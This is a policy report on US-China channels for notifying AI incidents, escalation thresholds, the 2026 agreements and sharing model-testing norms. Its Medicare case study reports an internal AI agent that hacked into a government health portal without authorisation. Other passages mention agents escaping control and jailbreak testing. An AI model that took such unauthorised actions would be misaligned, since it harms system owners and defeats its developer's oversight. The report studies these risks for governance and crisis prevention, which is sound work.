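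A threshold based on harm may be reached too late. If criminals steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, its developer may discover the theft but has no way to see what the thieves do next. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that three kinds of event should trigger escalation before anyone is hurt: stolen weights, AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control by the developer. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

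They combine these triggers with tests for the severity of harm, its spread across borders, whether it can be reversed and whether several small incidents share a cause. This sorts incidents into three groups: those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert to other countries and those that need no international response. Gomez and colleagues tried this on ten real or constructed incidents. Five called for coordination, two called for an alert and three needed no international response, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Elmgren and Koh also propose three tiers, which would determine when governments use their channel and how it works in each case.

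### From the company to its government

The information needed to recognise an incident is usually split between the developer, who has the model's logs, and the victim, who sees an intrusion but may not know that an AI system was responsible. The Future Society (2026), reporting on a meeting in Athens about preparing for serious AI incidents, lists late detection among its main findings.

After detection, the developer has to tell its government. Several laws now require this for at least some incidents, but they would provide uneven information for a diplomatic channel. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes California's SB 53 as requiring companies to report theft of model weights, but Gomez and colleagues point out that the law counts a theft only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. They find that the European Union's AI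 Act also mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred. New York's RAISE Act gives companies about 72 hours to report, according to GCSP. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice have between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to inform the authorities promptly if they detect illegal content or misuse, and deepfake services have a similar duty, according to the Future of Life Institute. These rules were written mainly to regulate content, so a company whose AI agent had escaped its control might not be sure that they applied.

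Voluntary reporting could fill some of the gaps. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a confidential reporting hub at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but does not punish companies. Confidentiality would probably make companies more candid, though they might hesitate if the government could pass their reports to China. Officials could address this by removing the company's name and anything about the model that the recipient doesn't need. But Dixon and Frase find that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They recommend combining it with mandatory reporting and reports from the public.

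### Who sends the notice, and what it contains

Elmgren and Koh suggest the US State Department, which already hosts the country's nuclear risk reduction centre, could lead with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the US government's main contact with frontier developers and tests some of their models before release. China's Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator, which has technical staff and is close to the political leadership. Elmgren and Koh hope notices could then reach experts without first going up the political chain.

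Chinese officials have left calls unanswered partly because they lacked the authority to speak, and civilian officials could have the same problem. A standing instruction that let a duty officer acknowledge a notice and pass it to engineers without approval would help, even if any further response required a superior's consent.

Existing forms are a reasonable starting point for the template. Reports under the EU code should include a timeline, the harm caused, the parties affected, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and a root cause. NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870* describes a draft international standard for the minimum data in an incident report. The draft deliberately does not specify which incidents to report.

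Few developers could identify a root cause within hours, so the first notice should be much shorter. In a hypothetical case, the US government might write that an American company's research agent entered a hospital server in Chengdu at 04:00, that nobody had ordered this, and that the company stopped the agent at 06:30. It could list the network addresses the agent used, say that it did not yet know whether other machines were affected, and promise another message by noon. The hospital could act on this information even if the Chinese government doubted the explanation.

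Elmgren and Koh want the channel limited to technical facts, without attribution or intelligence. This is a good way to keep arguments out of the channel, but the sender should still be able to state its own intentions. A statement such as "Nobody ordered this" may be the most important part of the message, even though it is not a technical fact.

The sender should give a brief notice before it is certain what happened and send the analysis later, because, as the Frontier Model Forum rightly says, rushed analyses are unreliable. The EU code has a similar sequence, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Two rival governments would need to take the same steps within hours and days.

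### What the receiver does

The receiver should first acknowledge the message so the sender knows someone has read it. Its technical staff can then check the addresses and times against their own records, disconnect affected machines and ask questions. Meanwhile, the political and military leaders deciding whether to retaliate need to know that a notice has arrived and how much of it the technicians have confirmed.

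Notifying another government of an AI incident takes preparation. The Future Society finds that the capacity to respond to AI incidents is often written into plans but missing in practice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that a leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. It also notes that senior American officials change with each administration. Routine messages would help new staff learn the system. Godek and Elmgren would add a joint review after each incident, an idea borrowed from the US-China maritime talks.

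### How much should a notice change the receiver's mind?

Suppose a power outage hits a country, and its government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival attacked it with an AI system and a 70% chance that the rival's system caused the outage by accident. Suppose also that the rival would send a notice after 60% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. All these numbers are invented. In 1,000 such outages, there would be 300 attacks and 700 accidents:

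| | Accidents | Attacks | Chance that it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice arrives | 420 | 30 | 30 in 450, about 7% |
| No notice arrives | 280 | 270 | 270 in 550, about 49% |

A notice therefore lowers the government's estimate from 30% to about 7%, and silence raises it to about 49%. The effect of a notice depends on the ratio between the two rates. Notices are six times as common after accidents as after attacks, so a notice divides the initial 3-to-7 odds of an attack by six. If notices also followed 60% of attacks, the estimate would stay at 30% whether or not one arrived.

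Across all the outages, the average estimate is still 30%. A channel cannot make a government less suspicious on average if its suspicions were accurate to begin with. It helps the government tell accidents from attacks, but in the example 280 of the 700 accidents bring no notice, perhaps because the company has not found the problem yet. After each of those, an innocent rival looks more suspicious than it would without a channel.

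The meaning of silence also depends on how much time has passed. An hour after the outage, even an honest government may know nothing, so the receiver should hardly change its estimate. Silence is much more worrying after several days of unanswered questions. This is a strong argument for letting the receiver ask for information as well as wait for it. A reply of "we are checking with our companies" shows that the other side has received the question, though it is not reassuring in itself.

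### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how these steps can go wrong. Documents released to the Australian parliament provide an unusually complete timeline, although the incident did not involve China or a government-to-government channel. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending and that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

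| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI's record until its email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email until it reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber officials | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Detection caused most of the delay. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company began the review after a separate July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without that incident, OpenAI might have found the Medicare breach much later or not at all. No channel between governments could have shortened this stage, because nobody yet knew of anything to report.

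OpenAI's delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny, the company wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and for the company's response. A brief notice in mid-August would have let the agency close the security hole nearly a month earlier.

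The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. A weekend followed, and the agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His complaint was fair, but an urgent warning sent to that inbox would have done little good.

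The breach would probably not have met Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident. It was a discrete event and the agent behaved unexpectedly, but the breach did not endanger life or property on a scale that needed an urgent, large response. It might have met the vaguer American test, since a foreign company's agent had hacked into a government server. Under the framework of Gomez and colleagues, the result depends on whether OpenAI lost control of the agent. The agent acted without authority, but there is no sign that OpenAI would have been unable to stop it if anyone had been watching. An alert seems the more likely outcome, and Gomez and colleagues chose the same for the misaligned autonomous agent among their test cases.

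Suppose the same agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server and Chinese defenders had noticed it in June. They would have seen an intrusion by an American AI system. If Beijing had asked, Washington could truthfully have said it knew nothing about the intrusion, but a guilty government would say the same. The danger of misreading the incident would have been serious even though the agent did little damage.

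For a confidence-building measure, the main test should probably be whether the other government might reasonably mistake the event for a deliberate act by a state, rather than how much harm it caused. The 1971 agreement similarly required notice of nuclear accidents that could create a risk of war. This test would cover the Medicare breach if it had happened in China, but not a chatbot's bad eating advice.

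### False notices, secrets, missing reports and speed

A government that has ordered an attack could send a notice calling it an accident, perhaps to delay the victim's response. If attackers in the invented example did this after 30% of attacks instead of 10%, a notice would lower the estimated chance of an attack only to about 18%. But to lie this way, the sender has to admit that the system came from its territory, which it might otherwise have denied, and supply times and addresses that the victim can check. If the victim catches the lie, it will distrust later notices, including true ones. These risks may not deter a government at the start of a major war, so the receiver should keep its defences up and treat the notice only as a reason to wait before retaliating.

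A full notice can reveal too much about the sender's AI capabilities. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network in a new way, a complete account would show Beijing what American models can do. The sender can usually limit this by describing what happened to the victim's machines, much of which the victim can see anyway, and leaving out how the model works. Stolen models are a harder case. If Washington warned Beijing that criminals had taken a frontier model, Beijing would have as much reason to copy the model as to help find the thieves. Elmgren and Koh include theft by third parties among the shared risks, but a government might well keep quiet about a theft until the thieves started causing damage abroad.

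Weak domestic reporting is a more basic problem, because a government cannot pass on what it does not know. If notices followed only 20% of accidents in the invented example, with the rate for attacks still at 10%, a notice would again lower the estimate only to about 18%, and silence would raise it to about 33%. If the receiver wrongly believed that its rival reported 60% of accidents, silence would dangerously raise its estimate to 49%. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that a channel takes time to set up and that waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long. Their argument is convincing as long as each government tells the other how much it can see of its own industry. Admitting that its companies have no duty to report an incident would embarrass a government, but the other side would then find silence less alarming.

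Some incidents may also move too fast for diplomats. In Ruhl's stock market scenario the two governments have only minutes. An agent can copy itself or spread through a network before anyone has completed a notice, and a notice would not stop it. Technical teams could automatically exchange addresses and other signs of an intrusion, as cyber security teams already do, and the two governments could authorise this in advance. But a decision to retaliate usually takes longer than an intrusion, so an explanation that arrives hours later can still matter. By the published timeline, the intrusion in the Medicare case lasted about an hour at most. The explanation took three months to reach the prime minister's office, and faster diplomacy could have saved only a few days of that.

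## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had publicly agreed on three things about AI. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has described several more understandings, including one on military AI, but the evidence for these comes mostly from his own speeches and interviews.

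| Date and place | What the two sides did or promised | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials exchanged views on AI | Official accounts, with no agreement |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments announced it |
| May 2026, Beijing | The governments would hold talks on AI | Chinese foreign ministry statement |
| May 2026, Beijing | A safety "protocol" | Bessent's remarks |
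| 20 September 2026, New York | Officials discussed an incident channel | Officials' remarks |
| 25 and 26 September 2026, Washington | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Written statements from both governments |
| 10 November 2026, New York | An exchange of testing practices | Bessent's prepared speech |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | No autonomous AI in major military actions | Bessent's television interview |

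### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

The United States and China recognised in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI, and their officials held the first round in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

The United States and China seem to have wanted different discussions at their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw AI as another part of the wider relationship, as climate talks had been. The Americans wanted a specialised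 discussion of managing risk. Chinese officials also objected to American export controls on advanced chips. According to Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, China's readout showed very limited consensus and no agreement.

That August, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported that the Chinese press release indicated a second round of AI talks would follow, but that round never took place.

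In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the September 2026 summit, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It is narrow, since a president who ordered a launch on the advice of an AI system that had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack would still be complying with its wording. Neither side offered the other any way to verify compliance. The statement may still be useful if it makes it harder for officials in either country to propose automating a launch decision, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has done so.

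The Geneva channel and the State Department post that Center had held both ended with the change of administration in Washington. One person who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue found that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

### From Beijing to New York

Interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments quietly discussed resuming talks on an emergency channel.

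Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that after the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would talk. Bessent, however, spoke of a protocol. Four months later the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel, but no protocol. Bessent may have been describing a hope, or using "protocol" loosely to mean the talks themselves.

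Bessent was also to lead the American side in those talks, though he did not seem prepared to share much. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk to America on AI, according to Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Outside expectations were low too. Paul Triolo thought a first meeting might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

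In one of the smaller, earlier contacts, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington later that week. Their teams discussed a channel for communicating concerns about AI, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful", as CNA reported in *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

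### Two texts from one summit

The White House published its account of the summit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from each account. The two passages are nearly identical, except that they use different names for the technology.

| | White House | Chinese government |
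|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text kept "AI", as did *Urgent* (2026), Xinhua's English-language bulletin on the agreement. The negotiators probably agreed on the rest of the wording and let each government choose its own term.

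The difference in terminology looks mostly cosmetic, but it could cause trouble later. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. If a simple autonomous drone crashed into a foreign ship, Chinese officials would probably call it an AI incident, while an American official who didn't want to report it could argue that nothing superintelligent was involved. A shared definition of what counts as an incident would remove the problem, whatever term each side used.

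Each government's public text on the AI channel is only one sentence long. By comparison, the 1963 hotline memorandum specified even the route of the cable, and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents listed the events that required a message. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, but neither public text includes that condition. China may have objected to it, or the two sides may have put off setting a threshold.

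The summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between the two countries' armed forces and communicating better during them, according to a Chinese foreign ministry announcement reported by ABC News. If signed, the memorandum may be better suited than the new channel to handling accidents involving military AI.

### Why the trade officials are involved

China's commerce ministry described the setting of the New York talks differently from the White House, which published its account a day later. He Yadong, a ministry spokesperson, said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" presumably means first under this mechanism, since officials had already met in Geneva.

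There are good reasons to include AI in the trade talks. The trade teams meet often and, unlike the Geneva delegations, have direct access to both presidents. Bessent and He Lifeng are therefore well placed to get an agreement onto a summit agenda.

But the arrangement also ties AI safety to trade, the most contentious part of the relationship. In September the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months. If the truce collapses, Beijing could suspend AI talks along with the rest of the trade agenda, much as it has suspended military talks because of disputes over Taiwan. Chip controls are another difficulty. China raised them in Geneva, and its trade negotiators are very likely to raise them again. The US Treasury and China's commerce ministry may also lack engineers who could interpret an incident notice at any hour.

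Trade officials may have opened the talks, and other officials may run them. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side in 2024 and released the Chinese account of the 2026 summit. The published passages do not name a lead agency in either country.

### What Bessent added in November

On 10 November, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the Treasury's prepared text, gives the fullest account of what Washington wants from the dialogue. The dialogue is meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. Bessent expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also described a direct channel for either country to promptly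 alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

Only one government wrote the speech. In it, Bessent said that both sides had agreed to the channel, but that he expected the exchange on testing. China's public summary did not list testing or human authority over decisions as areas of work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

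His description of the channel is slightly more specific than the September texts, because it implies that each government would report on its own country's models. That would cover a case in which an American company's agent broke into a Chinese server. It is less clear who would send the alert if criminals in a third country used a Chinese model that anyone can download.

### Did the November session take place?

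Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though Trump gave no details. Washington had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

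Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had also reached an understanding about military AI. He said that humans should be involved in any military decision and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Taken literally, requiring human involvement in any military decision would rule out ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because there is no time for a person to decide. A ban on autonomy only in major military actions could allow them, depending on what counts as major.

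Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should control military AI appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but there is weaker evidence that both governments accept it.

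It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Officials may have met privately, or the two sides may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had described the superintelligence dialogue as part of the Shenzhen meeting. A conversation between presidents would arguably satisfy the September wording, but it could not replace a session between experts.

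There is also no confirmation that the incident channel is operating. It may be a pair of telephone numbers, a secure link or only a plan.

### What the public documents leave open

The September texts and Bessent's speech leave four practical questions unanswered:

- Which incidents call for a message? Bessent's word was "serious", which could mean a number of deaths, a stolen model or an intrusion into a government network.
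- Who sends and receives messages, and are they on duty at night?
- How quickly must a government send an alert or reply to one? "Promptly" could mean an hour or a week.
- What should the recipient do next, and can it ask questions or expect a later report?

Godek and Elmgren proposed procedures for such a dialogue in the same month as the summit, so the gaps are not due to a lack of ideas. The two governments may have settled some of these questions in private, as navies often do. But if an American developer doesn't know what its government has promised to report to Beijing, it cannot pass on the right facts in time.

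Staffing seems the most urgent of the four, because China has left calls on other hotlines unanswered. A competent duty officer could handle a first incident sensibly even without a perfect threshold.

### How analysts and sceptics read the agreement

Most analysts treat the agreement as useful but unfinished. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. According to EconoTimes, he argued that the two countries still haven't agreed on when an incident warrants notice or how to respond, so one could misread a technical event as an attack. This is a fair criticism of the channel as announced, but not a reason to oppose it.

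In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, argued that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". They wrote that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Although they published a few hours before the White House released its account, their description is still reasonably accurate, since the two governments issued parallel statements and no joint text on AI has appeared.

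According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even this. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful, telling the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management appeared to be an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

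Some American scepticism comes from within the government that made the agreement. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) recalls that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. These objections do not rule out a hotline, but they suggest that the administration would resist using the dialogue to prepare limits on AI development.

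Chinese doubts are harder to find in print, probably in part because Xi has personally endorsed the agreement and Chinese experts seldom criticise his decisions in public. In print, they tend to argue for modest cooperation despite distrust. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks, and recommended practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

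Former US officials argued in July that AI talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This argument may well persuade American hawks, but it could also make Chinese officials more cautious, since it gives them a good reason to bring a short prepared statement and answer few questions.

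### Why agreement came in 2026

The usual explanation for the renewed talks is that models with strong hacking skills frightened both governments. Officials in Washington supported part of this explanation, attributing the talks to shared alarm over Mythos. The timing also fits, since the Trump team had shown little interest in the dialogue it inherited but began exploring an emergency channel within weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

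The evidence about Beijing is thinner. American officials claimed that Chinese leaders shared the alarm, but they had some interest in presenting the concern as mutual. Chinese scholars express similar fears. A text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that other states could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation, and that neither country benefits if small groups gain dangerous biological capabilities. But these are academics' views, and they show at most that such arguments were respectable in Beijing.

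Summit diplomacy probably mattered as well. Bessent boasted that the two leaders had never met so often in a single year, with meetings in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen followed by a fourth planned in Miami. The leaders need results to announce at each meeting, which gives negotiators a deadline, as Nixon's 1972 trip to Moscow did for the US and Soviet navies. An incident channel is a convenient result because it requires little of either government and limits neither country's industry. The leaders cannot as easily announce an agreement on tariffs or Taiwan.

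Both explanations could be true. Alarm about powerful models may have put AI on the agenda, while the series of summits provided a date and a reason to accept vague wording. This inference rests on timing and a few officials' remarks, and Chinese records could change it. If relations worsened, fear of powerful models would still give both governments a reason to keep the channel staffed, even through a trade war, but the need for summit results would disappear if the summits stopped.

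## Can rival states share AI testing norms without giving away secrets?

In November 2026, Bessent said he expected an exchange of testing practices with China. That exchange could lead to shared testing norms, meaning common methods or expectations for evaluating models, and neither side would have to hand over a model. Rivals can probably share definitions, report formats and general procedures at little risk. Tests for dangerous abilities are much harder to share, and even friendly governments have reasons to keep parts of them from each other.

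### What each kind of sharing reveals

This table ranks seven things that governments could share, from the least revealing to the most:

| What they share | What the other side gains confidence in | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Both sides mean the same thing by a term such as "loss of control" | Very little |
| Reporting formats | Results are readable, and gaps in them are obvious | Which facts a government prefers to leave out |
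| Test protocols | Scores from two laboratories are comparable | Techniques for getting more out of a model |
| Public test sets | Either side can repeat the other's test | Nothing secret, but developers can train on the questions |
| Results | Each side knows roughly what the other's models can do | Who is ahead, and where a model is weak |
| Dangerous-capability test items | The test is realistic and hard enough | Instructions for an attack or a weapon |
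| Model access | Reported results are true of a particular model | Ways to copy or defeat the model, and the tester's own secrets |

The order is approximate. A detailed protocol can reveal more than a public test set if it includes good elicitation, the work of finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction improved performance on many tasks, so it was useful to evaluators, but developers also adopted it to improve their products.

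Testing a rival's AI model can expose both sides' secrets. If Chinese officials tested an American model on its developer's servers, the company could read every question and learn what worried Beijing. If the company gave them the model itself, they could copy it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing works only if both the model's owner and the tester can keep their secrets, and finds that current methods protect testers especially poorly.

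Allies face milder versions of these problems. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, should withhold some categories of information from their partner institutes abroad and decide on others case by case. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), Canada's institute recommends matching disclosure to the audience. Under this approach, trusted governments and a model's developer could learn how testers got past its safeguards, but the public could not.

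A government is unlikely to trust a rival, so it can safely share roughly what it would be willing to publish. Meetings between rivals can still be more useful than just reading each other's publications, because laboratories that follow the same published method can get different results and often have to talk to find out why.

### A test for help with cyberattacks

Suppose the United States and China both want to know whether new models could help criminals break into a company's computers. Each government builds a simulated network and tells a model, working as an agent, to take control of a particular server.

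Rival states would first need to agree on what counts as success. Suppose a model takes over a test server in one attempt out of five. A laboratory that allows a single attempt would report a 20% success rate, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success would report about 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Without a shared definition, the two governments might think they had tested very different models. They can agree on a definition without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

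A common report form would be nearly as safe. It could cover the model's version, the number of attempts, the tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on and how uncertain the result was. The governments could also describe how they isolate the simulated network and who grades the attempts. For practice, both could run public hacking exercises, though the solutions may be in a strong model's training data, or the model may solve nearly all the exercises anyway.

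Test results are more sensitive. If Washington reported that an American model took over the server in 90% of attempts, Beijing would learn that American models could be powerful weapons. Washington might prefer to report only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. Beijing would learn less but would still know whether to worry.

The test tasks are the hardest part to share. If a task uses a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed, anyone who reads the task learns a working attack. A realistic simulation may also reveal too much about the real network it is based on. Bucknall and colleagues warn that studying the risk to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would give a rival.

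Records of the model's failures can also help an attacker. If a log shows that the model got through four machines and then stopped because it misread a configuration file, a criminal with the same model would know where to help it. For sensitive tests, ISED recommends that evaluators describe how they built and validated the tasks, possibly with a few synthetic examples, instead of releasing the real ones. An invented task about fictional software could give a rival an idea of how difficult the test was, but it would not prove that the secret tasks were equally difficult.

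### Three joint exercises among friendly governments

The best evidence on shared testing comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments on friendly terms founded in November 2024. Its members have run three joint exercises, mainly to compare methods rather than to judge whether particular models were safe.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
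| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Open and closed models, not named |
| Subjects | School mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to jailbreaks, hacking | Agents that might leak data or assist fraud, hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, in the tests on leaks and fraud |

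In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes separately tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. On the same set of school mathematics problems, Singapore reported 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the three teams met weekly and shared their code and output logs to find out why their scores differed. The differences came from the software that extracted the model's answers and from limits on how long the model could reason. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

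If rival Chinese and American laboratories had published that gap, with scores of 90% and 96% for the same model, each might have suspected the other of incompetence or manipulation. The three institutes found an innocent explanation because they could look at each other's code, and code for testing school mathematics contains nothing dangerous.

Some of the differences came from choices rather than mistakes. On a reading comprehension test, the American team spent extra time on its prompts and got a score of 82.7, which is closer to the model's best performance. The British team used basic instructions and got 73.3, which is closer to how the model performs without much help.

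The second exercise tested whether results held across languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members created 6,000 translated prompts and used AI models to grade most of the answers. The grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found errors, particularly in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. For the hacking tests, the members agreed on prompts and software in advance, which saved time compared with the first exercise. France also contributed an internal hacking benchmark, which Britain ran, though France would be very unlikely to give the same benchmark to a rival.

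The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan and use tools as well as answer questions. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the results to July 2025, when the members met in Vancouver. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, among the participants.

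The participants used about 1,500 tasks to test whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. In their best languages, the two models behaved safely in about 57% and 35% of cases. The best rates in the earlier conversational tests were around 99%, but the models and tasks were different, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in 23% to 28% of cases and were usually more lenient. This matters if two governments plan to exchange scores that no person has checked.

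In the hacking tests, bugs in the simulated machines affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but the bugs may have lowered the measured success rates. A government could honestly tell a rival that its model could not carry out an attack when the test was faulty. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process made almost no difference to these models, but UK AISI warns that a limit set too low could hide what more capable models can do. Today's models are much more capable than those of 2025, so governments would need to keep revising any shared limit.

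### The network today, and China's place outside it

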